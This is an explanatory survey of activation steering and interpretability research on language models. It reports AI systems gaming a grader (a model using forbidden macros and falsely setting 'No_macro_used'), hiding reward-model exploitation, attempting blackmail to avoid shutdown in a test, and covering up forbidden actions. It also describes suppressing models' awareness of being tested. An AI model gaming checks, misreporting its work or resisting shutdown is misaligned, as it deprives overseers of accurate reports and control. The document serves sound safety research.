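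In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors consist of the dictionary features labeled with the same concepts. Across 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matching feature was among a vector's top 20 components in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The vectors may work without those features, or the features may be mislabeled. Jørgensen and Hansen's success with better labels makes mislabeling plausible.

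### Effects on other topics

Even a correctly labeled feature doesn't give precise control if steering with it also changes things the label doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test of this, used 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. It steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the effects on tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

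Raising a feature called "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, possibly because the model overemphasized gender. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by about 22%. The feature supposed to be about immigration changed the immigration answers by only 4%.

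Anthropic suggested that the concepts behind these features may be correlated. If opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often appear together in the training text, overlap between their representations could help the model predict that text, as Prieto and colleagues found for words. In a small trial, the researchers used prompts instead of steering and found comparable side effects. Some of the spillover may therefore come from associations the model has learned, which a cleaner feature would not remove.

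Broad effects can also be useful. When a feature for considering multiple perspectives was raised from 0 to 5, age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with little or no loss of accuracy on the bias test. However, the tests were all multiple choice and covered 29 features out of millions.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured spillover with artificial sentences, so that they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the dictionary features predicted only one of these properties. The researchers then steered Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B with the best feature for each value of a property, such as past tense or positive sentiment, and used a probe at the last layer to see what had changed.

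The researchers divided the intended change by the total of the unintended changes. For dictionaries of the type in the toy example, the average score was about 0.3, meaning the unintended changes added up to about three times the intended one, although that total covers seven to nine other values. TopK dictionaries did better, averaging 0.45 to 0.84. The researchers set each feature to five times its highest normal reading, so some of the spillover may have come from steering so strongly.

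Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusing requests. The model refused harmless requests more often and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though it didn't refuse any of the test questions. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on two models and found that side effects on other behaviours could be severe, depending on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. Steering can also weaken a model's trained safeguards.

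*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction found from limited examples may include other things that happened to occur alongside the concept. More varied examples could reduce this, but some overlap with other concepts remains even in a perfectly measured direction. Removing the unwanted part of a vector can also remove part of the intended concept. In the toy example, "boats" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "finance" is (1, 0, 0). Removing the finance part of "boats" leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which points exactly along "rivers". The new vector would no longer raise "finance", but it would also no longer distinguish boats from rivers.

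### The same vector on different prompts

A steering vector that works on one prompt may fail on another. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors were "not a panacea" and needed more work to produce the desired behaviour reliably. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when the labelled examples gave similar directions. Each pair of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, gives a difference between activations. If these differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well.

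Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that poor vectors are only part of the problem. For each test prompt, they compared the model's activation on the prompt alone with its activation on the same prompt plus a request for the concept. The difference is the best steering direction for that prompt. A steering vector is typically an average over many other prompts, so it has one part along this direction and another at right angles to it.

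In tests with 100 concepts on small Gemma and Llama models, researchers gradually shrank the part of the steering vector at right angles to the prompt's own direction. The concept then appeared only with stronger steering, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. This isn't a practical remedy, because finding a prompt's own direction requires a version of the prompt that already asks for the concept.

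Gao and colleagues found that prompts with similar directions didn't tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.03). Their explanation is that when there are more concepts than dimensions, different concepts can produce the same difference. In two dimensions, for example, a difference of (1, 1) could be one unit each of two concepts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), or 1.41 units of a third at (0.71, 0.71). They proved that without knowing which concepts make up the difference, nobody can reliably predict the outcome from the steering vector and the prompt's direction. A dictionary that identified those concepts for each prompt might help, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

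### Several concepts at once

Beaglehole and colleagues successfully combined concepts by adding their vectors, but this doesn't always work. Hewitt cites Hong and others (2026) and *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) as evidence that steering several concepts at once is hard to do robustly, although both also offer techniques that help. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports earlier findings that adding several vectors at one layer can be destructive, but that combinations can succeed with suitable layers and strengths.

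According to *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes another way to steer several attributes, a simple cause is that some vectors are much longer than others and dominate the sum. If "cautious" had a length of 10, "concise" had a length of 1, and the two were at right angles, their sum would have a similarity of 0.995 with "cautious" and only 0.10 with "concise". Scaling both vectors to the same length fixes this, but the vectors can still interfere with each other. If their similarity were −0.5, adding one unit of each would raise each reading by only 0.5 instead of 1.

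Features can also interact when they barely overlap. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, whose similarities to one another were at most 0.24. When they suppressed one at a time at a strength of −500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, it sometimes kept the layout of the recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". Across all the prompts, 7 of 72 answers broke down this way, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations about equally far in random directions.

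When one of these three features is missing, the other two may make up for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, suppressing a single feature with an equally large push did about as much damage as suppressing three together, so the size of the push seems to matter more in that model than the combination of features.

Such interactions may be exceptions. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the sum of the two separate effects accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the result. This finding and Hewitt's second result could both hold, because Hewitt searched for vectors whose sum would behave unexpectedly, while Mueller and colleagues chose features that predicted particular properties and measured the effects with a probe on simple sentences.

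If the effects of steering different features add up and grow in proportion to strength, developers could cancel some side effects. Suppose one feature raises "positive" by 2 and "past tense" by 1, while another raises "positive" by 0.5 and "past tense" by 2. Adding the first and subtracting half of the second would raise "positive" by 1.75 and leave "past tense" unchanged.

Some of the difficulty also arises without steering. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) found that models struggle to combine concepts when prompted to, even if the concepts seem independent.

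### How much strength a model can take

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied the effects of strength in a simplified model, where steering changes each token's raw score at a constant rate. The probabilities still change unevenly, because the tokens compete for a total of 100%. For illustration, suppose that each unit of steering towards joy adds nothing to the score of "fine", 1 to the score of "happy" and 2 to the score of "ecstatic":

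| Strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

As steering gets stronger, "happy" first becomes more likely, then less likely as the probability of "ecstatic" grows. A word's probability can therefore rise and then fall even when the raw scores change in exact proportion to the steering strength. At high strengths, one token takes nearly all the probability, which helps explain why models steered too hard repeat a single token.

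Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated the cost to the model's general ability. For small strengths α, its prediction error on ordinary text grows as

increase in error ≈ ½ V α²

where V measures how unevenly steering changes the scores of the likely tokens. Because a well-trained model is already near its lowest error, a small push in either direction can only raise it. Doubling a small strength does about four times the damage. The researchers found the predicted pattern in eleven language models, using a million tokens of web text. This is an average, so steering can still improve a particular task, such as the translation of Python into C++ in the *Science* work.

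When steering is very strong, the prompt stops affecting the output. A model rescales its final activation to a standard size before scoring the tokens, so a large enough steering vector overwhelms everything else in the activation. With very strong steering towards joy, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The usable range lies between these extremes. In Anthropic's experiments, it ran from about −5 to 5 for all 29 features, and scores on general knowledge fell sharply beyond it. In the larger model Gangloff tested, adding a mathematical vector worked only when it was scaled to between 15% and 55% of the length of a typical activation, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory implies that the best strength also varies with the prompt, so a fixed setting can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

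Some reported ranges of usable steering strength may be too wide. Common checks for broken text look for very short answers and repeated words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that text passed these checks at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Multiple-choice tests can miss the same problem, since the model only has to choose an answer.

### What a better map could fix

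Wrong labels are the easiest problem to fix. Researchers can base a label on how the output changes when they turn a feature up and down, as well as on the passages that activate it. A label made this way would have included the "we" answers in Gemma.

Developers can use a map to spot overlap, but not to separate concepts that the model links. Distances also leave out some relations. Gangloff's vectors reflected how closely two mathematical concepts were related but not which one included the other. A probe could still detect from the model's activations whether an object was an example of a concept, and so could vectors that Gangloff calculated differently. The model therefore contains some of the information missing from a map, and a better method could recover it.

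Knowing how a model groups concepts can't prevent the problems caused by steering too strongly, because steering along even a well-chosen direction has side effects. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that cleaner vectors might widen the range of usable strengths.

Non-linear responses are the hardest to map. Researchers can't detect them from how similar the features are, as the three nearly perpendicular Qwen features show, so they would have to record the effects of steering at several strengths and in combination. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs. If effects usually add up as Mueller and colleagues found, researchers could test the features one at a time and calculate the combined effects, but if interactions like Hewitt's are common, they would have to test every combination they planned to use.

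## Case reports from laboratories and working systems

Companies that train large models can read and change every activation, so they could steer their models at any time. In their published work, they have mostly used this access to find out what a model represents but doesn't write. When they have changed a model's behaviour, they have usually done so in tests or during training.

### Describing an activation in sentences

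A dictionary label describes one feature, but hundreds of features can be active on a single token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs.

The tool is an autoencoder, like the ones that build dictionaries, but it rebuilds activations from text. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training reduces the squared error

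loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The verbalizer therefore does best when its text contains whatever the reconstructor needs to know about h.

Nothing in this loss rewards readable text, so the two networks could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text. As a check, they paraphrased finished explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered text, so it wasn't relying much on unusual wording. After full training, the explanations captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic sees the explanations' readability as their main advantage over dictionaries, which produce output that trained researchers still have to interpret.

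Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the tool's explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in its original language. The explanations helped the researchers decide where to look, and the obvious remedy is to correct the data, which requires no steering.

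In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method, which traces the influence of features, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

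A third case came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the explanations, it was thinking about how to mislead a grader, but none of this appeared in its written answer.

Explanations also contain many false statements. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. People can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model believes.

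This required a model whose hidden behavior the researchers already knew. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI agents then investigated the model without being told what it had been trained to do. With the explanations, they could find the root cause of its behavior even without access to the training data. A dictionary trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biases in reward models, and it didn't reliably help.

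That success depended on the layer. At a later layer, the explanations named individual biases but not their common cause. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the modified model, so it could draw on what that model had learned.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Part of the training for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The explanations don't show how concepts are arranged, so a developer couldn't use them to predict which neighbouring concepts a change would affect.

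### Steering with an edited explanation

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can make a steering vector by editing an explanation. They rebuild an activation from each version of the text and take the difference:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

new h = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. When the first line ends "had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, so the researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house". Steering worked only about half the time, though, and some of the lines were broken.

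In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, odd numbers became much more common, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't name the answer, so the vector probably changed how the model represented the situation rather than just making a particular word more likely.

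However, small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface. They offer both tests as evidence that the explanations reflect something the model uses, and don't claim to have a better steering method.

### Words a model is ready to say

An Anthropic paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for directions tied to single words. Anthropic describes these as patterns that could influence what Claude says if asked, even if Claude isn't about to say the word.

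To find them, the researchers calculate what happens when they nudge one token's activation at layer ℓ very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations of that token and of later ones. A table called the Jacobian records these shifts. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of tokens in which the second, t′, is the same as the first, t, or comes after it:

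J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average across contexts, the direction for "spider" most raises the score of "spider" at the current position or later in the text. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt. Suppose a nudge raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts, and changes the score of "the" by 4, −4 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so the nudge is generally connected with "spider" but not with "the".

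The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the list in several layers. As Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the list in successively later layers.

The lens also gives evidence of grouping. After Sonnet 4.5 read just "shark", the lens's list included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a long series of unrelated words, only about six of them were on the lens's list at any point. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were on it after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't yet read. When a single colour word followed a series of animals, colours replaced most of the animals on the list. The researchers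 interpret this as the model representing the category through its members, not remembering dozens of separate items.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people can report and reason with information once the brain makes it widely available. The researchers argue that these word directions function similarly in a model, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

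The lens gives unreadable results in about the first third of the layers. It can name only concepts that have a single token of their own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, such as which of two people in a story is afraid. *Circuits Updates – October 2026* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and largely ignores the clusters that give poor results.

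### Exchanging one concept for another

To test whether a model uses these directions, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two concepts and left the rest of the activation alone. This takes some care when directions overlap. Suppose that the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant":

2 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.06, 0.08)

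The dot product of this activation with the "ant" direction is 1.3, nearly all of it interference from "spider". The researchers instead solve for the amounts of the two directions that together produce the activation, which gives 2 for "spider" and 0.1 for "ant". Swapping these amounts changes the activation to (1.3, 1.6).

Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6 when a prompt asked about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The prompt contained neither word, so the swap changed an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps with a randomly chosen concept from the same category produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

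A single swap, France for China, also changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so reading the lens beforehand gave some indication of whether a swap would work.

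The researchers then asked how much of an ordinary concept vector these word directions account for. They built vectors from average activations, much as other steering researchers do, and split each into a combination of word directions and a remainder. The table shows how well swaps worked with each part. In the first test, the model names an item it has chosen, such as a sport, and a swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answers two-step factual questions, and a swap succeeds only if the new answer is the most likely one.

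| Part used for the swap | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The concept vector's word-direction part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The word-direction part held only 6–7% of the variation in the vectors in the first test and 10–15% in the second, so most of a concept vector had little to do with what the model could report. Maps based on cosine similarity compare whole vectors, so two features could lie close together because the rest of their vectors are similar, yet differ in the small part that affects these answers. The researchers didn't test this with a map of features.

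### Behaviour that a swap leaves alone

Even a successful swap changes only some of the behaviour that depends on a concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read a question about the passage. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was visible in the lens in every case. Someone who tested the swap only by asking the model to name the language would have overestimated its effect.

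To test which abilities depend on these word directions, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment and finding answers in a text barely changed. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the researchers used the widest range of layers. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics declined much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

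A safety test that covers only simple classification could miss serious damage from an intervention. A model can also keep its general language ability after a change that disables its reasoning.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes informal tests, largely designed and run by an AI agent, on open models. The effect of a nudge kept weakening as the text went on, without levelling off within about 1,500 tokens. If this is right, a single nudge early in a long conversation would gradually lose its influence.

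### Steering as a test condition

Before releasing a model, companies publish system cards that describe the model and how they tested it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's researchers have used steering to make models less likely to recognize tests, as a way to improve the tests rather than the models' everyday behaviour.

Researchers auditing Opus 4.6 made a steering vector by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested. They added or subtracted this vector at every layer, at up to about 10% of the length of a typical activation, which generally kept the text coherent. In nine safety tests, they steered the model away from awareness of being tested. In six of them, the model showed almost no awareness before steering. In the other three, steering steadily reduced the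 signs of awareness both in the model's writing and in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations.

The explanations revealed that Claude was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. The researchers explained 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding work and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it was being tested. These rates are useful for comparisons, but a 20% rate doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

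The workspace paper tested whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words indicating that the scenario was artificial. The model identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs before the change and 3% after it. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180.

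Recognizing the test was therefore one reason for Claude's good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still declined to use blackmail in 93% of the altered runs. The lens also helped identify what to remove. An altered model in a test differs from an unaltered model in a real situation, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often Claude would attempt blackmail outside a test.

### Changing a model's character

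Narrow training can change how a model behaves in general. OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it on insecure computer code or on bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this training. The feature most responsible for the change was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced them.

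This is one of the clearest cases in which researchers used a dictionary to explain a problem in a widely used model. But steering wasn't needed to fix it, because further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour.

In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025), researchers calculated a difference-in-means vector for each of several traits, including malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. They then trained small open models on flawed data. The further this training moved a model along a trait's vector, the more the model showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

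Steering a model away from a trait after training weakened the trait but could lower the model's score on general knowledge. The researchers also tried adding the unwanted trait's vector during training and leaving it out afterwards. If the vector already pushes the model towards malice, for example, training on flawed examples has to change the weights less to produce the same shift. This method limited the unwanted traits with less damage to general ability.

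Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a map of many characters. The researchers collected activations while three open models played 275 roles. The main direction of variation ran from roles that resemble an ordinary assistant, such as a consultant, to fanciful ones, such as a ghost. To hold a model near its usual character, they set a minimum reading τ along this direction v, which has a length of 1:

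new h = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

If the minimum, τ, is 4, an activation with a reading of 5 is unchanged, while one with a reading of 1 is raised by 3. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount. Applying the minimum roughly halved harmful answers to role-play prompts meant to get around safeguards, with little or no loss on tests of ability. This is better evidence than most steering results that mapping a model's concepts is useful, because researchers found the direction from the arrangement of the characters. But the direction is very broad, so the result doesn't show that researchers could adjust one narrow trait as cleanly.

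Training can also change a model's concepts without any steering. In the workspace paper, researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. In later tests without the request to reflect, its average dishonesty score in reports on its own work fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" also appeared in the lens as the model read the prompt. Removing 176 related directions raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

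On a second test, in which hidden instructions encouraged deception, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 related directions raised the trained model's score only to 0.23, and also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. The new concepts therefore accounted for most of the improvement on the first test but only part of it on the second.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

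Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra improved Qwen3.5-0.8B by changing 0.016% of its weights. The small model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score for following instructions tripled.

Takehi and colleagues described this as reading and writing weights "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that the experiments used different techniques. Astra identified some very small networks by reading their raw weights but used Python programs to fix Qwen.

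A short calculation shows how a change to weights can amount to steering, as ZhiW and colleagues found that this one did. An MLP produces its output y by multiplying the activity a of its neurons by a matrix W. If someone replaces W with (I + vsᵀ)W, where I is the matrix that leaves any vector unchanged, the new output is

(I + vsᵀ)Wa = y + (s · y) v

This is steering along v, with s setting the strength. The edit is permanent, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs.

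The improvement is much larger than in most steering results. Much of it probably came from letting Qwen use abilities it already had, since the original model often got stuck in loops before it finished an answer. Steering is well suited to a case like this, where the model has one clear fault and a single direction can correct it. The result doesn't show that a similar edit could give a model knowledge it lacks, or improve a model without such a fault.

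### Building concepts in from the start

All of these methods look for concepts after training. Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, instead built named concepts into its model Steerling-8B. The figures below come from the company itself.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs describes how it first compiled about 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents. It then trained a program to label text with these concepts, and applied it to more than a trillion tokens. Just before the step that scores possible tokens, Steerling-8B expresses its activation as a sum:

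h = Σ cᵢ eᵢ + Σ uⱼ gⱼ + r

The eᵢ are directions for the labelled concepts, the gⱼ are directions the model discovered for itself, and r is whatever remains. The amounts cᵢ and uⱼ vary from token to token. The score of a token y, whose scoring vector is w, is then

w · h = Σ cᵢ (w · eᵢ) + Σ uⱼ (w · gⱼ) + w · r

Each concept's contribution to the score is exact. If w · eᵢ is 0.5, raising concept i by 2 units adds 1 to the score of y.

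This avoids a problem with ordinary steering, where many later layers can transform the change before it reaches the output. But the concept directions can still overlap, raising one token's probability still lowers that of others, and each new token affects the text that follows. The remainder r can also carry information about a concept after someone turns down its labelled part.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the company hadn't specified. They include British spelling, words for "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. On the company's coherence measure, most specified concepts scored around 0.35–0.45 and most discovered ones around 0.20–0.30. An LLM judge rated the two groups about equally clear, mostly at 7 or 8 out of 10. The company labelled the discovered concepts from the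 words they make more likely, so these scores don't show how precisely a user could control the model with those concepts.

The concept components make up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. It also reports that the drop in performance stayed roughly constant as its models grew. Its largest model has only 8 billion parameters, so this is still a prediction for the much larger models that most people use.

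### Monitoring and the search for causes

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from decomposing models. According to Lindsey, the team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

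One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, companies have a greater need for tools that read them directly.

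Real incidents are another reason to read a model's activations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A partial reading can help investigators learn what the model was responding to when it acted, even if nobody understands the whole model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it could measure progress. So two leading laboratories have put practical results ahead of a complete account of how their models work.

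None of this work describes a widely used product that relies on feature steering for its everyday answers. Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6 in tests, and Golden Gate Claude was a 24-hour demonstration. Some products may still use steering, since companies don't publish everything about how their products work.
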